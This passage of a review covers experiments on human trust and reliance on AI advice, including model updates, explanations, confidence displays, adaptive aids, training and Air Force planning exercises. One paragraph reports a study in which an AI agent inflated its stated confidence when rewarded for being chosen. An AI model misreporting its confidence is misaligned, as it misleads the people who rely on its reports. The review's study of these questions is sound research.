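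Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last, so timing alone did not explain the low trust. Individual groups differed by a statistically significant amount only in the military role, where trust was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower among people who saw a serious error last than among those who saw a minor error or none.

This evidence about timing is weaker than it first appears. The most informative comparison, between a serious error at the start and the same kind of error at the end, is not among the significant differences. Averaged over both levels of severity, trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. When the researchers left out the people who saw no error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

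A running estimate of the machine's accuracy that gives older outcomes less weight would by itself make a late error lower final trust more than an early one. If each new outcome cuts the weight of older ones by 5%, an error on the first of 14 images has lost about half its weight by the end. At 35%, it has lost nearly all of it. A single rating right after the last image therefore measures a late error's effect when it is strongest and can't show how long the effect lasts. One participant who saw the error first wrote that the AI had gone from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

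These results don't rule out lasting harm from early failures. In the simulations by Lebiere and colleagues, early failures mattered because people who gave up on a machine stopped collecting evidence about it. Freel and colleagues showed everyone all 14 images, so an early error couldn't stop people from seeing evidence that might restore their trust. They also measured only the trust people reported, so we don't know whether anyone would have rejected more recommendations.

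### Expectations that carry over

People may also judge a machine by how well it did on an earlier task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same simulated AI for three tasks, in varying order. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten trials in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

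When a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next tended to be about 3 points higher (about 4 in a simpler analysis). Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 90% accurate, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is 40% accurate. Their estimates would be about 15 points apart when they began planning trips, even though they would be using the same AI for the same task.

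Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence of how well it will do on another, and participants couldn't have known in advance that it would be misleading here. When the researchers left reported beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Because the order of the tasks was random, a tendency among some people to rate everything highly can't explain that result.

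Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a similar link in an experiment on detecting deepfakes, where people's willingness to agree with an AI depended on how capable they expected it to be.

In their later reanalysis of the same 7,200 decisions, Biswas and colleagues looked for reasons why many people's reported beliefs stayed the same after feedback. Some participants never changed their reported belief in any of the 30 trials. These people had not simply met fewer surprises. The average gap between what they expected and what happened was 44 points, compared with 45 for everyone else. Nor had they started out well calibrated:

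| | Average error in belief at the start of a task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| People who never changed a report | 29.5 points | 29.5 points |
| People who changed at least one | 30.5 points | 21.1 points |

People's knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and general tendency to trust automation did not reliably predict whether their reports would stay the same throughout a task. The situation mattered more. Reports were somewhat more likely to change after an AI error than after an equally surprising success. They changed about 37% of the time in the first three trials of a task and 29% to 33% of the time later.

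If people revise their beliefs less readily as a session goes on, they will be slower to notice a machine that deteriorates late. But by the later trials people had also seen more outcomes, so each new one should have changed their beliefs less. Rounding or tiredness could also produce smaller revisions in later trials.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Software can also change all at once. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their experiments, so anyone who had learned when to believe it has had to learn this again for another model. A newer model is often more accurate, but *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate update can still lower how well the person and the machine perform together. This happens when the new model makes errors where users had learned to trust the old one.

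Suppose a navigation system makes 100 recommendations, 60 on motorways and 40 in an old town. At first it is always right on motorways but right only half the time in town. An experienced driver has learned to accept its motorway recommendations without checking and to ignore it in town, where the driver's own choices are right 70% of the time. An update then makes the system perfect in town but wrong on ten of the 60 motorway recommendations.

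| | Right on motorways (of 60) | Right in town (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Driver with old system | 60 | 28 | 88 |
| New system alone | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Driver with new system and old habits | 50 | 28 | 78 |

The system gives ten more right answers, but the driver's results get worse by ten. The driver's over-reliance on motorways is now 100%, although the driver is still doing what worked before.

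Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

$$\text{Compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the example, the old version was right in 80 cases and the new one is still right in 70 of them, so compatibility is 87.5%. A developer who trains the new model in the usual way minimises its average error and takes no account of where the errors fall. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new ones:

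$$\text{Quantity to minimise} = \text{error on all cases} + \lambda \times \text{error on cases the old version got right}$$

With *λ* (lambda) at zero, this is ordinary training. As *λ* rises, the new model keeps more of the old one's right answers but may improve less elsewhere. The researchers tried the method on three high-stakes classification tasks. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, while the penalty let them choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. The accuracy lost for each gain in compatibility depends on the data and on how far *λ* is raised.

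Whether an incompatible update is worthwhile depends on how quickly users relearn. Suppose a compatible version of the navigation system keeps all 80 of the old right answers and adds six in town. Its total of 86 is lower than the incompatible update's 90, but the driver's old habits still produce 88 right decisions. With the incompatible update, the driver makes 78 right decisions until he or she learns to accept every recommendation, and 90 after that. If relearning takes 100 recommendations, the driver makes ten fewer right decisions in that time than with the compatible version, then two more for every further 100. Making up the loss takes another 500 recommendations, and a further incompatible update before then would start the process again.

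A compatibility score doesn't show where the new errors fall. Suppose a third update is also right 90 times and has the same compatibility of 87.5%, but all ten of its new errors are in town. The driver ignores the system there, so he still gets 88 right, compared with 78 when the new errors are on motorways. To predict the harm, developers would need to know which recommendations people have stopped checking.

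The measure suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. It's harder to apply to a language model that words each answer differently, because someone first has to decide what counts as getting the same case right.

### When only the explanation changes

An update can also change the reasons for a model's recommendations without changing the recommendations themselves. In Wang and Yin's first experiment, 361 people judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous with advice from an AI, which highlighted the two features that had influenced it most. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Everyone received the same recommendations, but the highlighted features were either the same as those the old model would have shown, partly different or almost completely different.

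People whose explanations changed reported slightly more change, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They followed the AI's recommendations about as often as the others did. A second experiment, on predicting whether borrowers would repay their loans, also found no reliable effect on how often people accepted recommendations. Participants in that experiment had their own opinions about which facts mattered, and their trust ratings rose or fell with how well the new explanations matched those opinions.

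Some people seem to have taken change as a sign of progress. Among the 98 who had learned the old mushroom explanations best, those who noticed more change tended to think the new model was more accurate, although they had received no feedback. A user who reasons this way would check the new model less when its errors are least familiar.

Wang and Yin kept the recommendations identical to isolate the effect of explanations. It was therefore reasonable for participants to keep accepting the recommendations at the same rate, and the experiment can't show whether a changed explanation would help people catch the kind of new error that Bansal and colleagues studied.

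### From trials to minutes

The experiment by Li and Steyvers took a median of about nine minutes, so people can learn a new pattern within minutes if they get an outcome every few seconds and the pattern stays the same. If the meaning of the AI's confidence scores had changed every ten trials, accuracy in the first ten trials would be a better guide to performance than accuracy in the last ten. With the overconfident AI, accuracy in the first ten trials was 55%, barely better than guessing. People might get faster at relearning after several changes, but they might also carry over expectations from the previous pattern, as participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues did between tasks.

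Feedback in these experiments was also unusually complete, because participants who received it learned the right answer whether or not they had accepted the AI's. Outside the laboratory, people who reject a recommendation often never learn whether it was right, so they may not notice when the AI improves.

The participants had only one task and little to lose, and the researchers did not combine a change in accuracy with a tight deadline. Some of the students without feedback noticed errors for themselves when an argument was false, but people who must act in seconds have less chance to do so. If they are also watching other equipment, they may miss the outcome. Outside the laboratory, people are therefore likely to need at least as many known outcomes to adjust to a change in accuracy, and probably more.

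The students who got no feedback are the closest comparison for a system that changes within minutes but whose results take hours to arrive. They were about as likely to follow an assistant that had just been wrong four times as one that had just been right four times.

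## Experiments on displays, delays and other aids to judgement

People can't correct their trust using outcomes that arrive hours later, but designers can change what people see with a recommendation, when they see it and what they practise beforehand. A useful aid leads people to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. An aid that only makes people warier also leads them to reject more right recommendations, and one that only makes them more willing to accept recommendations leads them to accept more wrong ones. Under a deadline, the time an aid takes to use also matters, since a driver five seconds from an exit can't read an explanation that takes ten.

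### Showing how the machine reached its advice

*Transparency* means giving people information about a machine's goals, its reasoning and the results it expects. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested it on 131 students, who each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, the student chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then learned which was right.

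In half the missions, students saw only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the other half, they also saw charts of its calculations, including every local condition, such as rain, that it had taken into account. Whenever the aid was wrong, it had overlooked one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the charts with the map. (A tenth of the right recommendations also contained a mistake, but one too small to matter.)

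Among students who saw no other extra information, the charts reduced under-reliance from 15% to 9%, but over-reliance barely changed, from 28% to 27%. Correct decisions took an average of 10.7 seconds with the charts and 11.9 without them. These rates imply that about 82% of decisions were right without the charts and just over 86% with them. In training, the same students had been right 84% of the time with no aid, taking 14 seconds. The comparison is rough because training came first, but the basic aid seems to have saved time without improving decisions.

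Students mostly used the charts as reassurance, though they could have used them to catch errors. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always study such information closely enough to test the advice. They describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew beforehand how reliable the aid would be. As the model of checking predicts, more transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability.

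Results elsewhere vary. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which transparency made operators more likely to accept right proposals and to reject wrong ones. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in most studies transparency made decisions more accurate without slowing them, but in some it had no benefit or strengthened the bias towards agreeing with the advice.

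In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, participants used the aid's advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Students in the 2024 experiment took about 12 seconds on average when they had 25, so a 12-second limit probably cuts short many of the slower decisions, including those in which someone has begun to doubt the advice.

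### Explanations in prose

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

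None of the explanations made decisions more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People took longer than the recorded response times, which leave out much of the reading because timing began only after the text had finished appearing word by word.

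Longer explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the model of checking, such explanations are harmful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, however, participants who saw explanations of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty were about as confident in their decisions as those who saw neither, with averages between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

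### Showing how sure the machine is

A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an early test, found that people who saw the scores relied on an AI less when its confidence was below 60% and more when it was above 80%. People who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally at every level. But *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that the display did not improve performance.

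In the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, about half of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. They accepted 36% of the wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident" and 26% of those labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected 9% of the right recommendations labelled "highly confident" and 13% of those labelled "somewhat confident". Students were more willing to accept advice with the "highly confident" label, but those who saw labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

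Even the less confident recommendations were right 60% of the time. With only two options, someone who can't check the recommendations should accept them all, so the confidence label can help only by showing people which ones to check more carefully. Students took longer over the less confident recommendations, but they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Pilots showed a similar pattern in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise. The pilots had to decide how to respond to ice building up in flight. Those who saw continually updated confidence in the advice were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. However, many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, some of which was right.

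Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effect of misleading confidence labels on AI advice. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The simulated AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the labels were correct (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

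A "high" confidence label made people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Participants who had started with a wrong answer usually accepted right advice labelled "high", but when it was labelled "low" they rejected it far more often than they accepted it.

The 20-point and 2-point gains compare cases where the confidence label pointed the right way with cases where it pointed the wrong way. Fregosi and colleagues describe these conditions as well calibrated and badly calibrated, but a well-calibrated machine that is 80% confident is still wrong one time in five, and the experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Every participant saw eight labels that pointed the right way mixed with seven that pointed the wrong way, so nobody could have learned how to read the display. The experiment shows how strongly a label moves people, but it gives only an upper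 limit on what a real confidence score could add.

Confidence scores can also become less informative without any change in the answers. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent answered multiple-choice maths questions and reported its confidence, either when asked directly or in a game that gave it an incentive to be chosen. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 inside it. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside. A person who had learned to accept all such answers would therefore accept twice as many wrong ones in the game.

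The form of the display also matters. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 study by Ojewale and colleagues of visual uncertainty cues on language models' answers, whose title includes the phrases "More is not better" and "fragility of trust calibration". Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that people verify a model's answers differently depending on how finely the display breaks down its uncertainty. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while the quality of the explanation made a substantial difference. A confidence score of 80% is probably most useful when the person can also see which part of the answer is doubtful.

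### Graded alarms

An alarm can show a system's confidence at a glance. A binary alarm has two levels, such as "danger" and "safe", while a graded one adds levels between them. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) compared a binary alarm with a four-level one at a simulated subway checkpoint, where 30% of bags held a target. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

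With the binary alarm, participants' ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones improved steadily as the system became more reliable. With the graded alarm, it improved as reliability rose from 70% to 80%, then declined at 90%. The proposed explanation is that the graded alarm's middle levels help when the system often errs, but add needless decisions when it rarely does. The analysis covered only 18 people, six at each level of reliability, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the decline. The experiment measured sensitivity, which combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. It found no reliable difference in response times.

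Earlier results were mixed too. Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms led to better decisions than binary ones. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which graded information about an aid's certainty did not help, whether it was given as a rating, a ratio or a percentage.

The subway experiment also included a third design, which showed participants only the bags that the system judged dangerous. When the system was 90% reliable, participants expressed the most trust in this design. It saves the most time, but over-reliance on "safe" verdicts is always 100%, because people can't check bags they never see. If the system's error rate were the same for bags with and without targets, it would wrongly clear 30 of the 300 bags with targets in every 1,000.

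### Holding the advice back

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept advice. In the simplest design, people give their own answer before they see the advice. In a timed game about aliens run by Swaroop and colleagues, players who answered first accepted fewer flawed recommendations but took about a third longer than players who saw the advice immediately.

Answering first gives people more protection against bad AI advice when they are confident in their answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, while the most confident adopted it 36% of the time. People who are confident but wrong will therefore often reject the AI's correction.

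In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of holding information back. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a working face-recognition model that was right in 92.5% of cases. None of the three significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing everything at once.

In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the model's judgement by pressing a key. They did so for only 27% of the pairs. When they didn't ask, they made fewer mistakes where the model was wrong and more where it was right. When they did ask, they usually followed what they saw. This makes sense if people asked because they were unsure, but then the advice reached them when they were least able to judge it.

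In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's judgement and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked in 13% of cases and then followed the judgement less often than usual, apparently because they already doubted it. When the judgement was right, this doubt made them less accurate. People who ask for more information can therefore go on to either accept or reject a judgement, depending on what they ask for.

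The third experiment had 86 participants and showed the advice only when it contradicted a person's first answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. That describes the advice people saw in this condition, of which they accepted 16% when it was wrong and 59% when it was right. Over all cases, the published figures give a different result:

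| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements that participants ended up sharing | 28% | 38% |
| Right judgements that participants rejected | 6% | 4% |
| Right final answers | 92% | 93% |

Of the 38%, 26 points come from cases where participants had already made the same mistake as the model. They saw no advice in these cases, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. The other 12 points come from participants who abandoned a correct answer. The design therefore reduced under-reliance but increased shared errors. Only about 15% of cases needed a second answer, but participants had to answer every case first without help.

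Kokje and colleagues also review two experiments on explanations that people see only if they ask. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition choices, Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance with this design than with explanations that were always visible, but they reported its results together with those for other forms of cognitive forcing. Papenkordt found in 2024 that people who asked for explanations rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice as often as before. Forcing people to take an extra step can therefore increase or decrease reliance, depending on what they get for taking it.

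### Aids that respond to a person's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the aid according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment, because a delay that helps a trusting person may only annoy a wary one. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for simulated patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

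When the AI's diagnosis differed from a doctor's first diagnosis, trust made a large difference to whether the doctor accepted it. In these cases, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

When trust was at 4 or below, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Across the tasks, this reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong (a *counter-explanation*). This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Neither aid caused an equal rise in the opposite error. The sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates fell by up to 38% with supporting explanations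 and up to 36% with counter-explanations.

Showing the same supporting explanations on every case worked less well, and the doctors' accuracy fell. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many explanations also see many misleading ones, and stop believing them.

They also tested pauses, but only on laypeople. When trust was high, a ten-second wait between the advice and the final decision reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. A pause seems to work when people have something to think about during it. The supporting explanations also came with a wait, so part of their benefit may be due to the extra time.

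When a real language model replaced the simulated AI, the combined approach lowered over-reliance at high trust from 56% to 42% and under-reliance at low trust from 65% to 44%. However, the high-trust and low-trust moments in the two groups may not have involved similar people or problems, because an aid that changes people's decisions also changes their later trust.

A harder problem for practical use is that participants had to report their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the record of answers and outcomes. Estimates from the best of five methods correlated only moderately with reported trust (0.51), and none of the methods identified moments of low or high trust well. Even reported trust may not be a dependable trigger, because *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found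 that a fall in reported trust doesn't consistently bring a matching change in reliance.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred trust from people's choices instead of asking them about it. They define over-trust as giving the machine a task that the person would do better, and under-trust as keeping a task that the machine would do better. The method needs only the person's choice and an estimate of whether the person or the machine is more accurate at that moment.

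One experiment tested warnings with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use automatic inspection or look at the picture themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. Participants inspecting by eye stayed at 85% to 90%. A warning appeared if someone chose automatic inspection in the storm after also choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

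A gauge showed the drone's current reliability throughout, but people who got no warning inspected only slightly more checkpoints themselves in the storm (22%) than in good weather (15%). Among those who got the written warning, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other warnings had smaller effects. Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written warning and 60% with no warning, a difference that could be due to chance, but a measure of how well potholes were distinguished from sound road improved significantly.

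The result is encouraging because this machine deteriorated partway through, and a warning worked where a continuous display had not. Several features make it less conclusive. Only 116 of the 194 participants got far enough to be included in the results, mostly because the others had steered the drone off its route. The warning appeared only after at least two poor choices, and because it followed the choice, it could influence only the next one. A manual inspection also took about 15 seconds instead of 10. Okamura and Yamada didn't test under-trust.

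The method also depends on detecting when the system has become less accurate than the person. A designer who has that information could instead limit what the machine may do, for example by switching off automatic inspection in a storm. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show a cue by predicting how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without it.

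### An algorithm that rates each opinion

Henrique and Santos propose adding a second algorithm that learns which opinions to trust in which situations. It is a *contextual bandit*, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while still playing. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each pull that bears on which machine will pay. The method works in five steps:

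1. The algorithm takes in the facts of the case, the opinion of each person and machine, and the team's provisional decision.
2. It estimates which answer will bring the highest reward.
3. It compares each opinion with that answer and marks those that match as ones to trust and the others as ones to distrust.
4. The team makes its decision and learns the outcome.
5. The algorithm updates its estimates for similar cases.

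Henrique and Santos tried three algorithms for the second step. One of them, LinUCB, gives each possible answer the score

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated reward} + \alpha \times \text{uncertainty of the estimate}$$

and picks the highest. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.70 and an uncertainty term of 0.02, and another has 0.60 and 0.15. The second wins, by 0.75 to 0.72, because the algorithm still has more to learn about it. This is a sensible way to learn over thousands of advertisements, but a doubtful one when a wrong answer shuts down a plant.

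To measure success, they add up what the team lost compared with the best possible decisions:

$$T = \sum \text{best possible reward} - \sum \text{reward obtained}$$

Person A, from the earlier example, made 84 right decisions in 100, so with one point for each, *T* is 16. In nine of the 16 wrong decisions, both A and the machine were wrong. The measure of Guo and colleagues excludes these nine, since no choice between the two opinions could have helped, so the loss by that measure is seven. The bandit may still recover some of the nine, because it can mark both opinions as untrustworthy. Despite its name, *T* measures the quality of decisions, not anyone's attitude.

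On data from three earlier experiments, the method would have raised total rewards by 10% to 38%, but no one used it while deciding. The estimate assumes that people would always have followed the indicator, which is itself a machine's recommendation that they might wrongly accept or reject. The method also needs everyone's opinion before it can rate any of them, and it learns from outcomes, so if the underlying machine deteriorates and outcomes arrive late, the indicator will be out of date.

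### Practice with known failures

Training happens before the decision, so it suits tight deadlines better than aids that people have to read or wait for. In principle, it can either correct a person's estimate of how often the machine is wrong or teach them to recognise its errors faster.

The best evidence for the first kind is Li and Steyvers's experiment, in which people learned to correct for an overconfident AI by making 50 judgements with feedback. They came to accept far fewer of its wrong answers. Judging by the published accuracy figures, they also rejected fewer of its right answers, down from about 28% to 7%. Li and Steyvers note that if people can learn this, designers may be able to use machines with less accurate confidence scores without losing performance. The scores would have to be wrong in a consistent way, unlike the mixed labels in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment.

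Telling people about a machine's reliability is quicker than letting them practise, but the results are less predictable. Kokje and colleagues describe their earlier experiment in which people followed the same face-recognition system more when they believed its accuracy was high than when they believed it was low. A statement of accuracy therefore affects both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, and it shifts these errors in the wrong direction if it is out of date. Kokje and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people took a system's judgements into account even after being told to ignore them.

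Teaching people to recognise errors seems harder. The students who chose uncrewed vehicles each saw 50 wrong recommendations and learned after every mission that the aid had failed, yet they still accepted more than a quarter of its errors. Some skills may hardly improve with practice. Kokje and colleagues cite research from 2014 showing that people who regularly match faces, or are trained to, are no better at it.

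None of these experiments compared people who had practised on a machine's known failures with people who had practised only on its successes. A machine that is right 95% of the time fails in only about five cases in 100, so a trainer has to add more failures, and trainees may then expect too many. In the earlier model of checking, the operator at *k* = 0.2 should check for 9.2 seconds when one recommendation in ten is wrong. An operator who had trained on a set where half were wrong, and believed this was typical, would check for about 25 seconds. This would catch 92% of errors instead of 60%, but the extra delay would raise the expected cost to 5.5, compared with 3.8 for the best check and 5 for no check. Trainers therefore need to tell people the real error rate as well as show them the errors. If an update changed the kinds of case the machine gets wrong, some of the practice would become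 useless or harmful.

### The aids compared

Counter-explanations, pauses and practice with feedback reduced over-reliance most clearly. The first two add seconds to each decision, and people need to see outcomes to learn from practice. Only transparency was tested by directly comparing a longer and a shorter deadline. The percentages in the table have different denominators because Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and their figures are relative reductions. Arrows show the change from the rate without the aid to the rate with it, or from before practice to after.

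| Aid | Time needed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Deadline | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency charts | About 1 second less | 28% → 27% | 15% → 9% | 25 seconds; a related test compared 25 and 12 | Students |
| Explanations in prose | Reading time | Rose | Fell | None | Online workers |
| Confidence labels | No clear change | No net change | No net change | 25 seconds | Students; pilots in an older study |
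| Graded alarms | No clear change | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | None | 18 people |
| Advice on request | A keypress | Somewhat lower, not clearly | Rose slightly | None | Laypeople |
| Advice only after a conflicting answer | A first answer every time | 28% → 38% | 6% → 4% | None | Laypeople |
| Supporting explanation at low trust | 15 seconds | No offsetting rise | Fell by 13–31% | None | Laypeople and doctors |
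| Counter-explanation at high trust | Reading time | Fell by 10–23% | No offsetting rise | None | Laypeople and doctors |
| Pause at high trust | 10 seconds | Fell | No offsetting rise | None | Laypeople |
| Written warning after poor choices | About 5 seconds more for each manual inspection | Less use of a failing machine | Not tested | 8.5 minutes for the whole task | Laypeople |
| Contextual bandit | Everyone's opinion first | Not tested on users | Not tested on users | None | Past data only |
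| Practice with feedback | About 9 minutes beforehand | 62% → 19% | About 28% → 7% | None | Laypeople |

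## Field exercises and records of everyday use

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers. To study professionals, researchers can watch them in a realistic exercise or use records from their everyday work. Exercises give researchers more control. Records cover far more decisions, but they seldom show which recommendations were right.

### Battle plans in seconds

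In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of exercises in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers built planning tools, and military staff tried them on simulated combat problems.

The second exercise, DASH-2, involved planning strikes on a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures that Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave to journalists that September. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the kind of sensor the weather required. Only someone who knows the sensors would notice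 such a mistake, and they would probably need more than a glance.

The Air Force's account is more favourable. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Both accounts can be true if people also produced many unworkable plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output.

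In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for plans made by people. The tools took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes. These figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article that quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director.

Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool also reformatted all the briefing data so its software could use them.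 The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the people's overall result, which favours the machine even if everything else is equal.

Plan quality also doesn't show whether the officers could tell good plans from bad ones. Neither Air Force article reports how many machine plans officers accepted, changed or rejected. Air Force researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but the article reports only their general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people remain at the centre.

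How much an officer's judgement could add depends heavily on the tool. Suppose an officer reviews 100 plans from the 97% tool and replaces each rejected plan with a new one that has a 48% chance of working. Spotting all three bad plans would add only about 1.4 good ones, and wrongly rejecting three of the 97 good plans would cancel that gain. If the tool's plans and the officer's own plans each worked 70% of the time, spotting all 30 bad plans would add 21 good ones, and the officer would have to reject every good plan as well to lose that gain. The calculation assumes that the officer's replacements are as good as usual on the problems where the machine failed, which may be too generous if those problems are harder.

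One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told the Air Force's writer that she was sceptical at first, but that her trust grew when she found that some of the tools' plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her remark, from an official press article, is weak evidence about trust in general, but it shows why reliance would be hard to measure here. An officer who reworks a machine's plan has neither accepted nor rejected it. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to record which of the machine's errors remained in the officer's finished plan.

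### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The best evidence on under-reliance among professionals comes from air traffic control, where researchers gave controllers only advice that would work. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reproduces the main experiment, which Westin had published with Hilburn and Borst in 2014. The participants were 16 controllers from Shannon, Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience. Twelve handled high-altitude traffic, three were finishing their training for it, and one worked in a tower.

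In the first session, the controllers worked without advice. Each short scenario contained one conflict, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The controller had to change the heading or speed of at least one. Each controller faced the same conflict four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points to disguise it.

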